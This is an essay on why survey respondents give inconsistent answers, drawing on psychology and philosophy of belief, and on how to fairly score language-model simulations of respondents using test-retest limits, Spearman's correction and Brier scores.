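In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, pointing out, for example, that Julie couldn't get pregnant and that nobody was hurt. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept their judgment, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people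 find reasons for them afterwards.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in 2015 that many respondents did have reasons. People tended not to believe the story's premise that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest broke a moral rule and was wrong even if harmless. After accounting for these beliefs, the researchers found hardly anyone who condemned the siblings without a reason.

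Their reply is persuasive about the interviews. Interviewers who reject "someone could get hurt" because nobody did are ruling out a good reason. Likewise, someone who condemns drunk driving doesn't have to change her mind when she hears that one drunk driver got home safely.

But agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the reason produced the judgment. In 2020 Cillian McHugh and colleagues found that many people who endorsed such a reason didn't mention it when asked to explain in their own words, or didn't apply it consistently to other cases. The number of people counted as dumbfounded therefore depends on whether we say someone has a reason when they recognise it but can't come up with it themselves.

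### Explaining how a policy works

A person may also have reasons for supporting a policy without understanding what it would do. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to rate their support for policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and how well they understood them. People then tried to explain step by step how the policies would work. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for their position instead didn't make people less extreme, which suggested that extreme opinions depend partly on people overestimating how much they understand.

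Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three failed replications in 2021, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. As in the original study, trying to explain a policy made people less confident that they understood it, but it didn't make their positions more moderate. So people seem to overestimate their understanding of policies, but there is little reason to think that their opinions depend on this mistake. For example, a voter can support cap-and-trade because she wants lower emissions and trusts the scientists who recommend it. Discovering that she can't explain how permits are traded gives her no reason to want higher emissions.

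### When people do know their reasons

The best evidence that people know why they choose comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each of their first three studies recruited 300 Americans, who each made 100 choices between two options. In two studies the options were homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and in the other they were films.

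Morris and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each attribute. If someone gives size a weight of 0.6 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.3, a home one step larger makes up for a kitchen two steps worse. The participants also reported the weights they thought they had used.

For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the reported and estimated weights. The averages were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, and 0.57 for films. They also described the homes studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

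About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, so they had the easy task of naming it. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

People might also have worked out their weights by watching themselves choose, or by knowing what most people want from a home. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is the comparison needed to test Nisbett and Wilson's theory, and it showed that people knew more about their own reasons than a well-informed observer did.

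Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had considered all of them or used a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between people, and those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others.

The conditions favoured accurate self-reports. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and the participants then made 100 similar choices in a row. The form for reporting weights listed the attributes, so anyone who favoured whichever home was on the right would have had nowhere to say so. Nisbett and Wilson could therefore be right about influences that people never think of, while Morris and colleagues are right about the ones people weigh up.

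People may know less about their reasons for more complicated choices. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) compared how much each attribute of a school weighed in parents' choices with how important the parents said it was, and reports an average correlation of only 0.39. That figure compares different parents on the same attribute, whereas Morris and colleagues compared different attributes for the same person, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the 2024 study, the weights parents reported would have led to a different choice of school in 16% of cases.

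People can also know how much weight they give each feature and still make the unstable choices that Clayton and colleagues found. A person can know that she cares twice as much about a home's size as about its kitchen and still choose inconsistently between two homes that are almost equally good.

### Knowing what, knowing why and being able to defend it

Suppose the woman from the congestion-charge example says she supports the charge because it would make the air cleaner. Knowing what she thinks, knowing why she thinks it and being able to defend it to a critic are separate abilities, and she can have any one without the others. She may be right that she supports the charge but wrong about why, if she supports it because her friends do. She might also defend it well with arguments she thought of only when the pollster asked.

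The stocking and film experiments cast doubt only on whether people know their own reasons. Morris and colleagues' results are evidence that people often do, at least when the possible reasons are in front of them.

Choice blindness experiments cast doubt on whether people know what they think, or at least on whether they remember what they said a few minutes ago, especially for opinions near the middle of the scale. They also show that people can fluently defend an opinion they didn't express. But they don't show that people's usual explanations are false. A participant whose answer has been swapped has no true reason for the new answer, so the reason she makes up is little evidence of how accurately she would have explained her real one.

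Moral dumbfounding concerns only the ability to defend an opinion, since the students had no doubt about what they thought. The policy experiments cast doubt on part of that ability, knowing how a policy would work. In the replications, people kept their positions even after discovering that they couldn't explain how the policy would work.

A survey answer can therefore be a good record of what a person thinks even if her explanation of it is wrong. Whether the error matters depends on what the answer is used for. The council doesn't need to know whether cleaner air is the woman's real reason if it only wants to predict how she would vote tomorrow, but it does if it wants to predict whether she would still support the charge once every car in the city was electric. Similarly, the life stories that some researchers give to language models could help to predict people's answers without identifying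 what caused those answers.

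## Philosophical accounts of a person whose answers conflict

A survey answer can contain measurement error only if the person has an opinion that the answer could misreport. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who gives conflicting answers has an opinion and, if so, what it is.

Much of this debate concerns people who say one thing and do another. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes a hypothetical philosophy professor, Juliet, a white American who has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black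 applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

Juliet would say the races were equal every time a pollster asked, so repeating the question would never reveal the conflict. The woman in the congestion-charge example, by contrast, gives contradictory answers. The same account of belief may not fit both of them.

### Belief as sincere judgment

On one view, Juliet believes what she says. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, calls this view intellectualism: when a person's words and actions conflict, her speech and conscious judgment determine what she believes. One reason for holding it is that beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and only states involved in language and conscious thought may be sophisticated enough to count as intelligent.

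Aaron Zimmerman defended a view of this kind in 2007 by looking at how we criticise people. Suppose a man absent-mindedly carries his rubbish to where the bin used to be. It would be odd to call him ignorant or argue with him about where the bin is, because he already knows. Similarly, there is little point in showing Juliet the evidence for racial equality, since she has read it and accepts it.

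But if belief is only sincere judgment, knowing what Juliet believes doesn't tell a black student how she will treat him. Schwitzgebel also worries that intellectualism makes it too easy for people to consider themselves free of racism once they have the right opinions. An intellectualist can reply that Juliet's grading is irrational, as well as unfair, because it conflicts with her belief in equality. But her sincere judgment is enough to make the grading irrational, whether or not we call that judgment a belief.

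In 2009, David Hunter took nearly the opposite view, arguing that people can have beliefs they themselves reject as false, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't. On that view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view but objects that it leaves out which side she would take in an argument and how she reasons when she stops to think.

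Buckwalter, Turri and Rose suggest in *Belief through thick and thin* that "believe" has two senses. They describe a student who accepts in physics class that the earth goes round the sun, but holds on to his parents' contrary teaching everywhere else. He believes the physics lesson in a thin sense, but not in a thicker, more practical one.

If sincere judgment settles belief, the woman supports the congestion charge on eight days and opposes it on the other two. Each answer is correct on its day unless she misheard the question, misspoke or lied. But people still have beliefs when they are asleep, so an intellectualist also has to explain what the woman believes when nobody is asking. The natural answer is that believing something means being disposed to judge it true whenever the question comes up. This works for Juliet, who would always give the same verdict. The woman would judge in favour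 of the charge four times in five, and intellectualism alone doesn't settle whether that is often enough to count as believing in it.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's own account starts from a 1949 example by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will say so and agree when others say it. He will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. On this account, believing something means having enough of the right dispositions to speak, act, think and feel.

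Juliet has many of the dispositions of someone who believes in racial equality, but lacks many others. Schwitzgebel concludes that she is in between believing in it and not believing in it, and that neither description is quite right. He had introduced this idea in *In-Between Believing* (2001).

He compares Juliet to a computer that almost always works but tends to crash after printing. It is fair to call the computer stable if his son wants to play games on it during a flight, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. A careful description would say when it crashes. Similarly, "she believes the races are equal" is a good answer for someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, but a bad one for a black student deciding whether to take her class.

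Schwitzgebel distinguishes being "in between" from being unsure. Darrell Rowbottom suggested in 2007 that people who are in between have a degree of belief that changes sharply with the context. Schwitzgebel replies that this leaves open what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She can also show both attitudes at once, for example by undervaluing a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

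The woman's eight yeses in ten aren't a degree of confidence either, since she might feel certain on all ten days.

To find out what she thinks, we would have to look beyond her answers. If she signs petitions for the charge, votes for councillors who back it and is pleased when other cities introduce one, she supports it, and her two "no" answers are mistaken. Schwitzgebel allows for such lapses. For example, a skater who doesn't warn anyone because the sun has blinded him still believes the ice is thin. But there must be limits to such excuses, or we could explain away any behaviour that didn't fit. If the woman's conduct is as mixed as her answers, she is in between supporting the charge and not supporting it, and neither "yes" nor "no" describes her accurately.

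### Separate bodies of belief

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis (1982) describes a contradiction in his own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so these beliefs couldn't all be true. If the first two were true, the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees from parallel.

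Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never believed the impossible combination. Once he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and decided that both ran northeast–southwest.

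*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) adopts Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas from which the person picks different maps for different tasks. On Egan's account, Lewis followed one consistent map on the street and another on the train. A single contradictory map wouldn't explain his behavior, because he didn't act like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible.

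A person can even act on two conflicting sets of beliefs at once. Egan describes a chess player who plays an excellent game but sincerely gives his friends terrible advice.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, record such divisions in an access table, which lists the information a person can use in each kind of situation. Their examples include a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist to draw a fat, beardless face. If we called her unsure about the beard, we would wrongly expect her to hesitate. If we said she believed both that the man had a beard and that he didn't, we couldn't distinguish her from a second witness who picked beardless men and described a bearded one, but an access table can. Juliet's table might have one row for debates about race and another for her judgments of particular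 students.

An access table with enough rows can fit anyone, but it would only list what the person does without explaining any of it. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be fine enough to account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to form a reasonably systematic description. This rules out the worst cases but leaves a lot to the theorist's judgment.

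This problem is serious in the woman's case. If she says yes when the pollster reaches her at home and no when he reaches her in her car, a table with two rows describes her well and predicts her next answer. But if nothing relevant differs between the days, the only possible rows are "days when she says yes" and "days when she says no", which don't explain her answers. Jenke and King's experiment with repeated reminders is some evidence that what comes just before a question isn't a simple trigger for the answer, but it doesn't rule out other triggers.

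Even if she has two fragments, it isn't obvious which one contains her opinion. Lewis counts something as true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. By that standard, "she supports the charge" and "she opposes it" are both correct, but "she both supports and opposes it" isn't. He accepts that we could instead require every fragment to agree, in which case she neither supports nor opposes the charge.

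Elga and Rayo reject the rule that one fragment is enough for belief. Following Schwitzgebel, they attribute a belief to someone if her access table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with it. They therefore agree with him about what belief is, and the table adds a record of when each kind of behaviour appears.

### Automatic reactions

Tamar Gendler would say that some conflicting reactions don't express beliefs. In *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007), she describes visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They must believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some still tremble and cling to the side. Gendler says the frightened visitors have an "alief", an automatic reaction that combines an impression of the situation, a feeling and an urge to act. Here the alief is something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

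Tamar Gendler argues that an alief, an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes, isn't itself a belief because it doesn't respond to evidence in the same way. She would hesitate while crossing a high glass bridge she was certain was safe, even if her child were in danger on the far side. She might lose that hesitation through practice, but not through argument.

It isn't imagination either. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched sugar go into two bottles and then labelled one "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to have a drink sweetened with sugar from that bottle. The word "cyanide" put them off even though they didn't believe the sugar contained any and had labelled it accordingly.

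Gendler also thinks a voter can believe in redistributing wealth between generations and yet have an alief that the "death tax", a hostile name for inheritance tax, is unfair. His vote against the tax may then reflect his reaction to the name more than his belief about redistribution.

On this account, as Schwitzgebel applies it, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. He objects that it separates judgment from habit too sharply. Habits can respond to evidence. For example, after he starts parking in a new place, he may walk there the next day without thinking about it. Conscious judgments often fail to respond to evidence. Juliet's bias also includes judgments, such as that a particular applicant isn't the most capable.

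Gendler can reply that some automatic reactions clearly resist evidence, and Schwitzgebel agrees that a man who trembles on a glass floor still believes it is solid. The fear affects little else the man thinks or does, whereas Juliet's bias affects much of her life. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims.

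This narrower view fits the evidence better. Gendler relied heavily on experiments such as one in which people walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences that contained words like "wrinkle" and "bingo". In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated that experiment with automatic timing and found no such effect. The reactions to the walkway and the cyanide label don't depend on such experiments.

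If the woman's two "no" answers come from an automatic dislike of the word "charge", she supports the policy and those answers are mistaken. We would then expect her to disown them when someone pointed them out, just as Gendler would disown reaching for a wallet she knew she had left at home. If she stands by a "no", it looks more like a judgment. But this test is unreliable, because choice blindness experiments show that people will also defend answers they never gave.

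### Opinions made on the spot

In the accounts so far, the woman has a view before the pollster calls, even if it is divided. Some psychologists argue that people often have no opinion or preference until someone asks.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence for this in 1971 by asking people about pairs of bets. In a later version of the experiment, one bet gave an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and the other a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. When people chose between them, 71% took the safer bet. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 67% asked more for the riskier one. So at least 38% (71 + 67 − 100) chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

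If people had looked up a stored preference, both methods should have produced the same ranking. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often build a preference while answering, and that the method of asking affects which preference they build. For example, naming a price in dollars makes them give more weight to the dollars they could win.

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He imagines that Tolstoy's Anna Karenina survives her suicide attempt and explains why she did it. Her explanation would be one more interpretation, and there would be no hidden motive to check it against. Chater thinks the same is true of real people, who improvise their beliefs and motives from moment to moment. On his view, Juliet has no stored belief, egalitarian or racist, and just produces an argument in a debate and an impression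 of a student in class.

Likewise, the woman has no opinion about the charge until the pollster asks, and then she makes one up. Her answer can't misreport an opinion she already had, though it could still be a bad answer, for example if she has the facts about the charge wrong.

The strongest objection is that many opinions last for years and predict what people do. Party identification, for example, is very stable in panel studies, and around nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its presidential candidate. People who invented a new answer each time would probably be less consistent.

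Chater replies that people improvise from memories of what they have thought and done before, so each answer sets a precedent for the next. An analogy that Elga and Rayo take from Rohit Parikh illustrates this. A customer who orders a book doesn't care whether the seller keeps copies in a warehouse or prints one for each order. If the seller always prints from the same file, every copy will be the same.

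This reply explains how an opinion can be stable without being stored, but it weakens Chater's conclusion. If a man's memories reliably lead him to say he is a Democrat and to vote like one, a survey can record something lasting about him. The case that people construct their answers is much stronger for questions they have rarely faced, such as what they would charge for a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40.

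### Whether there is a fact to record

The woman's 80% chance of saying yes is a fact about her on any of these accounts, even if she makes up each answer from scratch. It is harder to say whether there is also a fact about what she really thinks that could make her "no" wrong.

Schwitzgebel thinks there are only better and worse ways of describing people, given the empirical facts and what we care about, so he doesn't expect metaphysics to settle what someone with conflicting answers believes. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he defends his account partly because it draws attention to how people live as well as what they say. For example, it would be misleading to tell a black student only that Juliet believes in equality, even though Juliet would pass a lie detector test.

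A researcher who calls the woman's "no" an error therefore needs evidence beyond her other answers. The evidence might be that she consistently acts in favour of the charge, or that she takes back the "no" as soon as she notices the word that put her off. Without such evidence, the eight yeses show only that "no" is unusual for her, not that it is wrong.

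## How to score a model against people who contradict themselves

A researcher can score a model against the woman from the congestion-charge example without deciding whether her two "no" answers are mistakes. But the score has to allow for them, because even the best possible model of her would sometimes predict the wrong answer.

Unstable answers also make some questions harder to predict. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compared people's consistency with a language model's accuracy on 68 questions. The model tended to be less accurate on questions where people contradicted themselves more (a rank correlation of 0.64). So if a model scores lower on one question than on another, the gap may come more from people's inconsistency than from the model's ability.

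### Why self-agreement is not a ceiling

A common adjustment is to divide the model's accuracy by test-retest agreement, the share of people who give the same answer both times. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that adjusted scores this way and reported 85% and 88%. A score of 100% is not necessarily the best possible result, because a model might predict a person's answer better than her own earlier answer does.

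But one answer from a person is a poor guide to her next. The woman says "yes" with probability 0.8, so she agrees with herself 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time, so its adjusted score is 80/68, or 118%. The model does better because it always predicts her more likely answer, while her own earlier answer is sometimes "no", which matches her next answer only 20% of the time.

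A synthetic respondent that said yes on a random eight days in ten would behave exactly as she does and match her answer 68% of the time, so 68% is the right benchmark for an imitation of her. A researcher who wants realistic respondents should prefer the imitation, but the model that always predicts "yes" is better for predicting what she will say.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 Americans and retested the real people after two weeks. On personality traits, the best simulations correlated at 0.86 with people's answers, and people's own answers from the two sessions correlated at 0.95. Dividing 0.86 by 0.95 gives 0.91, but the paper reports an adjusted score of 1.00. The adjusted score is probably higher because it averages each person's own ratio, so a few inconsistent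 people with ratios far above 1 can raise it.

An adjusted score can also make a poor result look good. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a language model was 72.7% accurate and people's retest accuracy was 81.6%, which gives an adjusted score of 89%. Predicting the average answer to each question for everybody scored 92.6%. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends including simple baselines like this one, because comparing language models only with each other can hide that they are all worse than a method that doesn't use one.

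### Best attainable accuracy

The best attainable accuracy is how often a predictor would be right if it knew each person's exact probability of giving each answer and always predicted the more likely one. On a yes-or-no question, if someone says yes with probability p, this predictor would be wrong about them with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The average of these error probabilities across people is the lowest possible error rate, usually called the Bayes error in machine learning (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*).

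Two rounds of answers put limits on the best attainable accuracy, even though they don't reveal anyone's exact probability. Suppose each person's probability stays fixed and their two answers are independent. Let e be the probability that a person gives their less usual answer, so e is at most 0.5. The best predictor always guesses the more usual answer, so it is wrong with probability e. By the formula from the repeated-question experiments, the person changes their answer with probability 2e(1 − e), which is at least e because 1 − e is at least 0.5. The best predictor is therefore wrong no more often than people change their answers, so test-retest agreement, the supposed ceiling, is actually a lower limit on the best attainable accuracy.

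Instability averaged 23% in Jenke and King's surveys, so the best attainable accuracy is at least 77%. It is exactly 77% if 46% of people answer by tossing a coin and the other 54% never change their answers, because the best predictor is then right about everyone in the second group and half of those in the first.

For a given amount of instability, the best attainable accuracy is highest if everyone is equally unstable. A predictor is wrong half the time about someone who answers by coin toss, and that person changes their answer half the time, which is one error for every change. Someone who gives their usual answer 87% of the time changes their answer 23% of the time, but the predictor is wrong about them only 13% of the time, which is little more than half an error for every change. If everyone changes their answer 23% of the time, solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.23 gives an error rate e of 0.133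 and a best attainable accuracy of 86.7%.

In general, if D is instability, best attainable accuracy lies between 1 − D and (1 + √(1 − 2D))/2.

| Instability | Lowest possible value of best attainable accuracy | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 23% | 77% | 86.7% |
| 35% | 65% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With more than two options, the best attainable accuracy is still at least the test-retest agreement, and it can't exceed the square root of that agreement. In Park and colleagues' study, people gave the same answer to 79.5% of questions from the General Social Survey after two weeks. If nobody's opinion had changed, a perfectly informed predictor would have scored between 79.5% and 89%. The study's best prompt-based simulations scored 72.8%, which is between 82% and 92% of the best attainable accuracy.

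Both limits can be wrong if their assumptions don't hold. If people choose their first answer by tossing a coin and then repeat it from memory, test-retest agreement is 100% but the best attainable accuracy is 50%. If everyone has a firm opinion but 23% change their minds between surveys, agreement is 77%, yet a well-informed predictor could have got every answer right in the first survey.

Treating each person's recorded answers as their true probabilities can also overestimate the best attainable accuracy. After two rounds, this method assumes that the 77% who repeated their answer are perfectly predictable and that the 23% who changed it are equally likely to give either answer. The resulting estimate of 88.5% is above the highest possible value, because many people who said yes twice would say no on another day. Ushio and colleagues prove that, on average, this kind of estimate never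 understates the best attainable accuracy, and that the bias shrinks as the number of answers per case grows.

The choice of estimate can change the conclusion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimated how close a program for identifying emotions in text had come to the limit set by people's disagreement. The result ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the method, where 1 means the program had reached the limit.

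### What a third answer adds

Imagine two towns where 77% of residents say yes to the congestion charge in any one survey and 23% change their answer in the next. In the first town, 54% always say yes and 46% toss a coin. In the second, 87% lean towards yes, 13% lean towards no, and everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time. A model could predict at most 77% of answers correctly in the first town and 87% in the second, but two surveys would give the same results in both towns, even if every resident took part.

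A third survey would begin to tell the two towns apart. In each town, 11.5% of residents say no in both of the first two surveys. In the first town, all of these people are coin-tossers, so half of them will say no again. In the second town, most of them lean towards no, and 77% will say no again.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) explains the general rule for repeated surveys of the same people. One survey gives the average of their probabilities, a second adds the average of the squared probabilities, and a third adds the average of the cubed probabilities. Two populations can match on the first two averages and differ on the third. The paper also shows that recruiting more people can't make up for asking each of them too few times.

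Even three surveys may not be enough. If both towns were evenly split between yes and no and equally unstable, the average of their residents' cubed probabilities of saying yes would also match, so three surveys would give the same results in each. A fourth would tell them apart, because about 17% of residents in the town with coin-tossers would say yes twice and no twice, compared with about 8% in the other. Converse's panel had only three interviews, which is partly why he couldn't rule out people who merely leaned one way.

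### Spearman's correction

For answers on a scale, researchers often report a correlation instead of accuracy. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a way to correct a correlation for random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the predictions)

Suppose a model predicts how strongly 1,000 people support the congestion charge, and its predictions correlate at 0.60 with their answers. People's answers correlate at 0.64 with their own answers two weeks later. The model always makes the same predictions, so its reliability is 1. The corrected correlation is 0.60 / √0.64 = 0.75. This estimates how strongly the predictions would correlate with each person's average answer if they were asked many times.

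The formula uses a square root because comparing two surveys involves two sets of noisy answers, while comparing a perfect model with one survey involves only one. People's answers correlate at only 0.64 from one survey to the next, but a model that predicted each person's average answer exactly would correlate at √0.64 = 0.80 with a single survey. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) mistakenly treats the correlation between two panels of human raters as the highest that a noiseless model could be expected to reach. If two panels correlated at 0.81, the limit would be 0.90.

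The average of markers' scores can agree with the true scores much more closely than the markers agree with each other. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) simulated essay markers who made random errors. In one simulation, the markers' agreement with each other was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average of their marks had an agreement of 0.89 with the essays' true scores.

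Spearman's correction assumes that the errors are random and unrelated. If some people really changed their minds between the surveys, the reliability estimate will be too low and the corrected correlation too high. In a small sample, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. If people repeat answers from memory, the correction will be too small. The correction also can't remove a lasting habit such as agreeing with everything, because the habit raises test-retest reliability.

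Even a valid correction can mislead when few people have opinions. Suppose reliability is only 0.1 and a model's predictions correlate at 0.30 with people's answers. The corrected correlation is 0.95, although 90% of the variation in the answers is random. The 0.95 describes only how well the model predicts the small stable part of the answers, so the 0.30 is more useful to someone who wants to predict what people will answer tomorrow.

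Correcting for the model's own randomness can be misleading too. If a company will run the model once for each customer, its results will include the noise that the corrected score leaves out. A correlation, corrected or not, also ignores the overall level, so a model that overestimates everyone's support by the same amount can still have a perfect correlation.

Park and colleagues applied Spearman's correction to correlations but not to accuracy, for which they say no such correction exists. For yes-or-no questions, the limits in the table above are the closest substitute.

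Random error in people's answers also weakens the correlations between questions, so a model can seem to exaggerate them. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 816 people's answers to a personality test and had the models predict those people's answers on nine other psychological scales. Correlations between scales were about 1.4 times as strong in one model's predictions as in the human data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human answers. When they added noise to a model's predictions, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.12.

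That experiment shows that noise could produce such a gap, but not that noise produced all of this one. The average internal consistency of the scales was 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for people. By Spearman's formula, that difference would make the models' correlations only about 1.16 times as strong as people's. Leaving out people who had answered quickly strengthened the human correlations by only about 8%, so the models probably also exaggerated the connections.

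### Scoring probabilities

Marking each prediction right or wrong gives a model no credit for predicting that the woman wavers, because predictions of 51%, 80% and 99% all count as "yes". The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better.

If a model gives the woman an 80% chance of saying yes, its score is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when she says yes and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when she says no. Over ten typical days, the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

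| Forecast of yes | Average Brier score | Accuracy if scored right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 80% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.52 | 20% |

Forecasting the true probability gets the best score on average, so a model can't expect to gain by overstating its certainty. A "no" from the woman doesn't make an 80% forecast of "yes" wrong, just as a dry day doesn't make an 80% forecast of rain wrong.

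Another advantage of Brier scores for unstable answers is that two surveys can establish the best attainable score, under the same assumptions, though they can't establish the best attainable accuracy. The lowest average score anyone could achieve is the average of p(1 − p), which is exactly half of response instability. If instability is 23%, the lowest score is 0.115, whether some people answer at random and the rest never vary, or everyone is slightly inconsistent.

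The model's excess over that minimum is the average squared gap between its forecasts and people's real probabilities. If its Brier score is 0.155 and the minimum is 0.115, the excess is 0.04. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so its forecasts are typically off by about 20 percentage points. A researcher can calculate this without knowing any individual's probability.

Researchers often convert a Brier score into a skill score, the proportion by which it improves on forecasting the sample percentages for everyone. A skill score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect foresight. When people's answers are unstable, the highest attainable skill score on a yes-or-no question equals the reliability of the answers. In the mixed town from the first section, where reliability was 0.25, a forecaster who knew every resident's exact probability would score only 0.25.

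A model's forecasts can be well calibrated and still have little skill. Forecasts are calibrated if people given an 80% chance of saying yes do so about 80% of the time. In the divided town, where four-fifths of residents always say yes and one-fifth always say no, an 80% forecast for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the opponents. Park and colleagues found that simulations based only on demographics were well calibrated but had a skill score of 0.03, compared with 0.28 when the model also had people's interviews and survey answers.

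### When random errors change the percentages

Random errors cancel out in a large sample if we measure each error from the person's own average answer, but they may not if we assume each person has a true "yes" or "no" and sometimes gives the other answer.

Suppose 90% of a town supports a congestion charge, and one in ten residents on each side mistakenly gives the opposite answer. Of every 100 people, 9 supporters will say no and 1 opponent will say yes, so the survey will show 82% support. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because the errors cancel only if the two sides are equally large.

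The distortion is worst for rare views. If 1% of people hold a view and 5% of people answer wrongly, about 6% will appear to hold it (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059). More than 80% of those people will have answered by mistake.

Such errors can penalise an accurate model. A model that correctly predicts 90% support for the charge will appear 8 points too high, and one that predicts 82% will appear perfect. The errors also shrink the differences between groups. If 90% of one party and 50% of another support the charge, the same error rate turns a 40-point gap into a 32-point gap, and a model that correctly predicts 40 points will seem to exaggerate the divide.

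If everyone has the same error rate e, a researcher can correct for it, as Clayton and colleagues do for choices between candidates. The true share is (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e), which here is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90. The correction makes sense only if there is a true answer for people to get wrong. That is reasonable to assume when Mercer's respondents claim to have been to the International Space Station. But if the residents who say no to the congestion charge are simply ambivalent, a model of today's answers should predict 82%.

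Small samples can have the opposite effect and make groups look more different than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with survey averages from many societies. It split each society's respondents into two halves and counted only the variation that appeared in both. About a fifth of the apparent variation between societies came from chance in who was sampled. Without this adjustment, models would seem to understate cultural differences more than they do.

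### How closely two human samples match

To compare a model with a population, researchers measure the distance between two sets of percentages. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. Earth mover's distance (or Wasserstein distance) also accounts for how far those answers would have to move.

Suppose two models match the public's answers on a five-step scale, except for 10% of people who should be on "strongly agree". The first model puts them on "agree" and the second puts them on "strongly disagree". The total variation distance is 0.10 for both. The earth mover's distance also counts how many steps away the misplaced answers are, so it is 0.1 steps for the first model and 0.4 for the second. This usually makes it the more sensible choice for an opinion scale.

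A third measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probability of each answer under two distributions. Park and colleagues avoided it because it is undefined if a model never gives an answer that some people give. Hullman and colleagues found all three measures in use, so scores from different papers often can't be compared directly.

Two samples of real people don't match exactly either. If a population is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question and we survey two random samples of 100 people each, the percentages who say yes will differ by about 5.6 points on average. With 1,000 people in each sample, the average difference falls to 1.8 points. A model whose error is no larger than this may match the survey result as well as another sample of people would.

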